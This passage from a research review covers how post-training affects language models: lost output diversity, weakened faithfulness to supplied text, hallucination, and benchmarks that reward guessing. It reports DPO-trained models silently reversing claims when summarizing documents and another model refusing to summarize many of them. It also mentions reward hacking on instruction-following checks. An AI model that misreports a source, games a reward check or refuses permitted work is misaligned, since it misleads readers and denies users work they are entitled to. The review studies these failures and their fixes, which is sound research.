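The similarity between models also doesn't show how much variety post-training removed. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list training data, alignment, memorization and contamination by synthetic text among the possible causes. One of their results suggests that preference training contributes. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed much less well among answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because small differences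 in average ratings are largely noise. But if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training at a small β will turn that accidental difference into a strong preference for one of them.

### Counting only usable answers

All these measures count bad answers toward diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that diversity has limited practical value without quality, and counts only differences between acceptable answers.

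Their main test asked models to write any program that accepts a given kind of input. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they produced identical outputs on all the inputs, however different their code. The simplest version of the score is then

effective diversity = (number of acceptable programs that behave differently) / (number of programs sampled)

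The study compared base models from the Llama family with versions tuned by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The preference-tuned models often looked less diverse on ordinary measures, but they scored higher on effective diversity than both the base models and those tuned by supervised fine-tuning. They also scored higher in a second test on creative writing, where a language model judged the stories' quality and similarity.

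An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run, and 18 of those behave differently from one another. A tuned model also writes 100, of which 80 run, and 40 of those behave differently from one another. Only half of the tuned model's working programs are distinct, compared with 90% of the base model's, but it still produces more than twice as many distinct ones. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their programming test, where preference tuning made the acceptable programs less varied but increased their number by more than enough to compensate.

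The evidence of narrowing still stands, but this result suggests that its practical effect depends on how the outputs are used. The tuned model may well offer a wider choice to someone who asks for ten story ideas and reads them all. Someone who can discard failures automatically might prefer to draw 500 programs from the base model and keep the 100 or so that run. A stricter quality standard could also change the ranking, since a program that runs may still be useless.

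### Changing the objective

If post-training recipes cause some of the loss, different recipes should be able to reduce it. One option is to change the objective, as Slocum and colleagues do when they weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

E[ r(y) ] + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) · log π₀(y)

where α sets the reward for variety. Setting α equal to β gives back the standard objective. The optimal model is

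π(y) ∝ π\*(y)^(β/α)

where π\* is the optimum of the standard objective. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred answer A, and a model trained with β = 0.1 gave A 98% of the time. If α is 0.2 instead, the share falls to 88%, and if α is 1 it falls to 60%, which matches the raters.

Like raising the temperature, the new objective flattens probabilities, but it does so over whole answers and keeps their order, so the best answers remain the most likely. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong.

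Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. It offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried. On hard grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it did 10% better than standard DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature.

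However, the more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt, and standard DPO remained best on easy and medium problems. Raising α far enough also lowered quality. On two multiple-choice tests of factual accuracy, models trained with a moderately raised α were as accurate as the DPO model or slightly more accurate, and they were less overconfident.

### Changing the preference pairs

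*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the pairs of answers that DPO learns from but keeps the DPO objective. Practitioners usually sample several answers and pair the one with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. Lanchantin and colleagues instead use a reward threshold to separate good answers from poor ones, then take the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most typical poor answer as the rejected one. Training therefore raises the probability of good but rare answers.

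One experiment used a prompt asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Training on the new preference pairs increased the share of unique names, places and jobs by up to 30% over the original model. The increase was up to 46% over DPO with answers sampled afresh during training, and the quality score was also higher.

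This is a favorable test, because the researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same prompt and selected the pairs partly by how rare those names, places and jobs were. In a second, more demanding task, the model had to suggest five keywords for a story, and the 1,000 titles in the test were not among the 5,000 used in training. The paper reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. Since the loss function was the same as in ordinary DPO, at least part of the usual narrowing must come from how developers choose the pairs.

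### Changing the reward

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus for novelty to the reward. A small network predicts the language model's internal state after the next token. The bonus grows with the network's error, but it applies only when the language model chose a token other than its most likely one. As the network is trained on similar text, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so the language model has to produce different text to keep getting a large bonus.

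The researchers used the same Reddit summarization task as Kirk and colleagues, with four newer models. They also report scores from before RLHF, which make it possible to calculate how much of the lost diversity the bonus restored. Each set of three scores in the table is for the model after supervised fine-tuning, after ordinary RLHF and after RLHF with the bonus. Outputs are more diverse when their wording is more distinct and their meanings are less similar.

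| Model | Distinct wording | Loss recovered | Similarity of meaning | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40, 0.21, 0.28 | 37% | 0.54, 0.70, 0.67 | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36, 0.12, 0.14 | 8% | 0.54, 0.76, 0.75 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37, 0.17, 0.24 | 36% | 0.55, 0.70, 0.68 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35, 0.23, 0.29 | 51% | 0.56, 0.67, 0.66 | 11% |

The bonus restored up to half of the lost variety in wording but less than a fifth of the lost variety in meaning. This may be because the bonus is given for individual tokens, so the model can earn it by rephrasing the same content. The loss in quality was small. Reward scores stayed level or rose slightly on this task and fell by at most 0.03 on a second task, instruction following. These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they could miss a decline that it doesn't detect. In a separate check on MT-Bench, a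 conversation test, GPT-4 rated the models trained with the bonus above those trained with ordinary RLHF.

### Changing the prompt

These three methods all require further training, so only people with access to a model's weights can use them. Jiang and colleagues see changes to training as an important part of the solution, because they would give every user variety by default. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company could get some of the same benefit by adding a better prompt that users don't see. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It more than tripled one measure of variety, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings differ.

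The ideas changed much less than the embeddings did. With the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a language model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas per topic, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether rewording the prompts made the metaphors better or worse.

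## Instruction tuning against faithfulness to sources and known facts

Post-training can also make a model worse at using facts, both those in a text the user supplies and those it learned during pretraining. Some of this decline starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Much of the decline depends on what the training data contain, and researchers have reduced it by changing the data.

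### Training for one aim at a time

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two datasets, one after the other. The grounded data were question-answering and summarization tasks whose answers must come from supplied passages. The instruction data were open-ended requests and conversations. They removed any instruction example that came with a supporting text to keep the datasets separate.

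In one direction, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model, on the grounded data and then on the instruction data. GPT-4's average rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But on abstractive tasks, where the model answers in its own words, faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as measured by an automatic checker that tests whether the passages support each sentence. Overlap with the reference answers barely changed (0.34 to 0.32), so measuring overlap alone would have missed this loss. On extractive tasks, where the model copies a phrase from a passage, faithfulness fell only a little.

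Conversely, Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, became more faithful when trained further on the grounded data, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49.

Answer length could explain both results. Training on the instruction data makes answers longer, which leaves more room for unsupported claims. The researchers compared answers no longer than the reference with answers at least 100 tokens longer than it. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, though more in the longer one. Grounded training makes answers shorter, and GPT-4 might have rated them lower for that reason. When the researchers kept only answers similar in length to the original model's, the drop in instruction following shrank from 36.8% to 22.0%, so length accounts for part of that drop, perhaps two-fifths.

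The fall in faithfulness is odd because the prompts for the grounded tasks included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages, so better instruction following should have made the model more faithful. The improvement evidently did not extend to this instruction. A likely reason is that the second stage of training contained no examples with a supporting text, so it never rewarded the model for using one.

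### Sampling, judging and retraining

The remedy in *Dancing in Chains*, called RESET, starts with a model trained on a mixture of both datasets and then has four steps:

1. Sample seven answers to each prompt, varying how random the sampling is.
2. Score each answer for task performance, plus twice its score for instruction following or faithfulness, depending on which dataset the prompt came from.
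3. Keep the answer with the highest total.
4. Train the mixed model for one more pass on 8,000 of these winning answers.

A second version sampled more answers per prompt, used ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 as the judge of instruction following, and kept only 2,000 answers.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, abstractive | Faithfulness, extractive | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
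| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grounded data only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both datasets, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then second version of RESET | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Plain mixing removed most of the trade-off. It brought instruction following within 0.04 of the original model's score while keeping nearly all the faithfulness that grounded training had added. RESET mainly added more faithfulness. Its largest gain over mixing on a single dataset was 18.8%, and its second version's was 31.3%. Some of this gain may be specific to the scoring method, because Wu and colleagues used the same faithfulness measures to select training answers and to test the model.

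### Evidence from newer models

LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. The experiment shows that changing the training data alone can make a model better at following instructions but less faithful, or the reverse. It can't show how much faithfulness a model loses in a modern pipeline, since developers now mix many kinds of task and add more training stages.

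Later studies suggest that better models still have this problem. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that models' reliance on supplied text first rises during instruction tuning and then falls, even as standard benchmark scores keep improving. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that, among the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested, base models generally followed text that contradicted their stored knowledge at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. Qwen3-8B was a notable exception.

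The training data may again explain the problem. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples whose answers depend on a supplied text were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined. Marking those examples during training improved performance on tasks that need the text. Adding more of them, however, may make models worse at answering when the user supplies no text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained with supplied texts used them better but relied less on stored knowledge.

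### Summaries that contradict their source

Preference training can add a failure that is harder to notice. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim models agree with and the other made a conflicting claim. The researchers counted a model's summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate disclaimer. They then subtracted each model's faithfulness on documents making the conflicting claim from its faithfulness on documents making the claim models agree with.

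Every model had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It grew during DPO, from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and from 4.2 to 31.2 in the 70-billion-parameter version. On safety-related topics, the larger model's summaries silently reversed the source's claim in 6.2% of cases before DPO and 46.9% after it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, but on those topics it openly declined to summarize in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. The gap therefore includes both open refusals and false reports, and the false reports are much more likely to mislead a reader.

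Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data marked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answers. To test a fix, they rebuilt the pairs to prefer the faithful summary and reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In their own training runs, supervised fine-tuning alone left a gap of 9.7 points, so the new pairs seem to have removed nearly all of the gap that DPO added.

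Prompting models to be faithful was less reliable and made five of 15 worse. Before the prompt was changed, Gemma 3 12B often restated a claim and added a separate disclaimer. With the new prompt, which prohibited added opinions, its faithfulness on one group of sensitive topics fell by 26 points.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A different problem arises when the answers in instruction data contain facts that the base model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it does not know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the base model each question many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size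 with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a validation set peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, accuracy closely followed a straight-line formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / N) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / N)

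In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% when they stopped training early, but 55.8% after it had learned the whole dataset.

One remedy was to replace the answers to questions about unknown facts with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model attempted from 43.0% to 61.8%, and additional training no longer reduced it. But the model attempted only 58.7% of questions, so correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Some loss of correct answers is unavoidable, because some of the guesses the model stops making would have been right.

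Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but dispute the usual explanation, that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught a model which country each of a set of invented places was in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most four for the codes. If the usual explanation were right, both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

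Their alternative is interference between similar facts. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on its answer about Milan is roughly

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ≈ learning rate × push toward "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

where the overlap measures how closely the model's internal representations of the two names align. Random codes overlap little with real cities, so learning them disturbs less.

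This is strong evidence about facts that the model used to know, but weaker evidence about questions it could never answer, where a habit of guessing would matter most. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on those questions in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts with the same number of abstentions, but varied the share of facts in the other answers that the base model already knew. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model abstained 214 times after training on known facts only, 13 times when half the facts were known, and four times when none were. The amount of factual detail in the training answers also varied somewhat, but the difference in abstentions is large. Training on unknown facts probably both makes a model worse at recalling what it knew and encourages it to guess.

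Kaplan and colleagues reduced this interference by penalizing the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy that had learned only the question format. Accuracy on known facts then fell by two points instead of about 15, and the model still learned the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with the penalty and 7.4 points without it, and the penalty did not lower general answer quality. But standard fine-tuning on Alpaca left accuracy only 2.6 points below the base model's, so ordinary instruction data may do only modest damage.

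### Matching training answers to the model's knowledge

Better-informed training answers can make a model less factual. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared biographies that Llama-2 7B wrote with and without retrieved documents. About 55% of the facts were correct with the documents and 39% without. After fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents, 35.7% of the model's facts were correct, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those written without them. Accuracy fell to 23.5% with DPO, when the preferred answers were written with documents and the rejected ones without.

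FLAME therefore treats factual prompts separately. For supervised fine-tuning, it uses the base model's own answers to those prompts and human answers to the rest. For DPO, it combines ordinary preference pairs with pairs chosen by a fact-checking system. With Llama-2 70B, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 42.3% under standard training to 47.9%. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. Using only the factual pairs on the standard fine-tuned model gave 47.1% correct facts, but the judge preferred that model's answers only 40.8% of the time. This loss in instruction following disappeared when the preference data included both kinds of pairs.

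The supervised half of FLAME did not help in later tests by Becker and colleagues. With Qwen 3 4B, 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported after this training, compared with 36.0% after standard fine-tuning. A small model's own answers contain many errors, and training on those answers may reinforce them.

Their alternative, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answers. A stronger model breaks each answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers every question twice. The stronger model then rewrites the answer to keep only the claims that the base model can recall fairly consistently, or replaces it with an abstention if too little remains.

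The share of supported claims in the model's biographies rose to 56.2%, largely because it abstained on 252 of the 500 people instead of four. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, based on the percentages. The model's IFEval score fell from 57.5 to 54.3 because it declined 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of those 30 were creative-writing tasks that don't require the missing knowledge, so abstaining more selectively should avoid this drop.

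Developers can also keep uncertain information and label it. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that removing unfamiliar knowledge from training data made answers less helpful and proposed training models to report their uncertainty after each answer.

### Reasoning training and ignored instructions

Training a model to reason at length can weaken its attention to instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 open reasoning models met every constraint on only 50.7% of prompts. The researchers also trained several Qwen models themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model lost the most:

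| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Prompts with every constraint met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other three models started near 10% and lost at most about two points, or nine prompts, so the general pattern is weaker than it appears in the table. The format reward, a small bonus for marking where the reasoning begins and ends, restored most of the 7-billion-parameter model's lost compliance but reduced its gain in mathematics.

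Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 59.3% of prompts instead of 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A simpler explanation for the training results is that most of the rewards depended only on correct answers, not on obeying constraints.

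If so, training on both aims should help, and it does. *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checks on whether instructions were followed made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model much better at following them, even in multi-turn conversations, which were not in its training data. Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints can make its answers worse, as Pyatkin and colleagues found with Tülu. To preserve answer quality, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus based on how likely the answer is. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters then met more of the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench, with answer quality close to or above its level before reinforcement learning.

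Instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in, have been harder to enforce. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that every open model it tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts, and that compliance fell further on harder problems. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor rewrites the first passage where the reasoning breaks the instruction, and the model trains on that edited passage instead of a whole new answer. This improved compliance and largely preserved the model's skills on the other tasks tested.

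## Rewards for answering and pleasing against truthfulness

Training a model on facts it does not know can encourage it to guess, and so can rewarding it for right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two causes. Text prediction makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model. Later training fails to remove them all because developers compare models on benchmarks that score "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument and adds an experiment.

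### Why base models state falsehoods

The first part of the argument builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which assumes ideal training text with no errors and at most one fact per document. The facts are arbitrary, so a reader can't work out one from the others. One example is what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to new sentences like this, because people keep writing them, but it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false. When the same model generates text, it therefore produces plausible lunches that are nearly all false, because false lunches vastly outnumber true ones.

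The rate of invention depends on how much probability a good predictor reserves for facts it has not seen. Statisticians estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If many facts turned up only once in the training data, many others probably did not turn up at all. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability,

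hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. If half of all posts about lunches appear once, about half of the statements a calibrated model generates about lunches will be hallucinations.

Here, "calibrated" means that statements the model generates with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text. The term usually describes a model's confidence in its answers, and a model can be calibrated in that sense without being calibrated in this one.

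Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive prompts and to training data that include abstentions. They do this by comparing generation with a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or invalid when half are valid training examples and half are random errors. Any language model can do the labelling. It calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem is

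err ≥ 2 · err_label − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err_label is the share of statements the model labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text.

The proof handles the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. The first is an error above the threshold, which has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the labelling task. The model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. The second is a valid statement below the threshold, which the model generates too rarely. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold the same total probability as real text does. The valid statements there can receive at most |V|/|E| of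 that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

Birthdays show how high this floor can be. The training data contain no information about a birthday they never mention, so we can imagine drawing the correct date at random after training has finished. No model can beat chance on such a date. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies

err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

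where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a birthday seen only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong dates per person, 364. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 19% wrong. The floor is also nearly exact, since Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model with an error rate of about s.

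Training on text prediction pushes δ toward zero. If δ were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the training loss, and training tends to make improvements that simple.

### Abstention removes the floor

A model that recalls every birthday in its training data and says "I don't know" to every other question makes no errors. It escapes the theorem by being miscalibrated. Real text sometimes states birthdays that the model never saw, and the model gives those statements no probability at all. Its δ is therefore about equal to s, and the two terms cancel. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can in principle remove it, at the price of answering fewer questions. (Other theorems, on the breadth of what a model can generate, concern a different limit.)

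Abstaining well doesn't require a large model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in that language. A model that has learned some Māori has to estimate its confidence, which is harder.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination relates to miscalibration and to the share of facts seen only once in training. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below the share of facts seen once.

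They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of them reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This is good evidence that making a model less calibrated can reduce its falsehoods, and it counts against the common practice of removing every duplicate from training data. But the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, so the formula is unsuitable for predicting a particular model's hallucination rate.

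The theory also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times online, which puts the theory's floor on hallucination near zero, yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. They give a similar explanation for errors in counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough, although a further assumption about the probabilities of facts fixes this.

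### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. Accuracy scoring counts an abstention as an error, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a one-in-365 guess at someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

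The effect appears in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, despite making almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing rather than greater knowledge.

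The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence level chosen in advance. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with 60% confidence would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. Accuracy scoring would still give it an expected 0.6 points for the guess.

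| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since an invented weight limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. If a benchmark deducts points without telling the model how many, its designers have in effect chosen one level of caution, and a model tuned for a different level will score lower.

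Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open-rubric evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with negative marking. In principle, one model could score best at every penalty level. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this approach, since a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

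### A test on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favor a safer system by running SimpleQA in February 2026 on four of the strongest models then available. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results with no scoring rule in the prompt. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point. Each cell gives the figure without the check, then with it.

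| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

Without the check, GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5 but also gave more wrong answers, because they abstained far less often. The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

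When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the check raised all four scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues take this as support for open rubrics. However, the check also raised all four scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone was enough to favor the check.

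Even without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score under the one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models adapted to it. With open rubrics, the mitigation also improved scores when errors carried no penalty, but only by one or two points. For that test, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

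The experiment shows which systems a scoring rule would favor. It doesn't test whether developers would train less overconfident models if leaderboards changed, though that is plausible.

### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to take stated penalties for wrong answers into account and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Classifying responses as correct, wrong or abstaining also leaves out much of what a careful speaker does, such as giving a rough date or asking what the user meant.

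A second objection is that models may not adjust their behavior enough. In the Nature experiment, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a more severe failure on three tests of science, mathematics and general expertise. Models kept answering almost every question even when penalties were high enough that the best policy was to abstain widely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also describes frontier models as "penalty-blind". The studies used different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement, but all three found that models answered too often when errors were heavily penalized.

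*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that a model's abstention can result from the prompt as well as from real uncertainty. More abstention therefore does not prove better judgment. To show that a model follows the stated threshold, researchers need to check that it abstains on the right questions.

Training may succeed where prompting falls short. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. Different values of λ produced models with different levels of caution. So far, these specialized models outperform a single model trained to handle varying penalties, the kind that open rubrics are meant to encourage. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aimed for one model that users could adjust, and its method put the confidence target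 in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that this method failed to teach distinct behavior for different targets, and proposes another way to train for the same goal.

*I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs in the prompt, along with norms of humility and truthfulness, without changing the model or the benchmarks. This could help a company that can't retrain its model, provided the model responds to such prompts.

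Access to a search engine reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but accuracy scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

### The hallucination tax

The case against accuracy scoring is partly an argument about how developers choose models. In reinforcement learning, the same scoring rule acts on the model directly, and its effect is easier to measure. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. They then gave the models problems with no answer. (Their word for abstention is "refusal".)

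Another model, o3-mini, created such problems by altering ordinary ones. For example, one question originally asked for the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15, and the altered version asks for "the previous angle". Others lack a necessary number or contain contradictory conditions. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Abstention fell in all four models after ordinary training, in some cases by more than 80%. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. This happens because, when every training problem has an answer, a guess sometimes earns a reward but "I don't know" never does.

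Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training first, then for this mixture. The first two columns show how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions, and the last two show accuracy on ordinary mathematics tests.

| Model | Abstention, word problems | Abstention, factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
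|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 70%, 70% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 72%, 72% | 57%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 70%, 70% | 57%, 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 43%, 40% | 15%, 12% |

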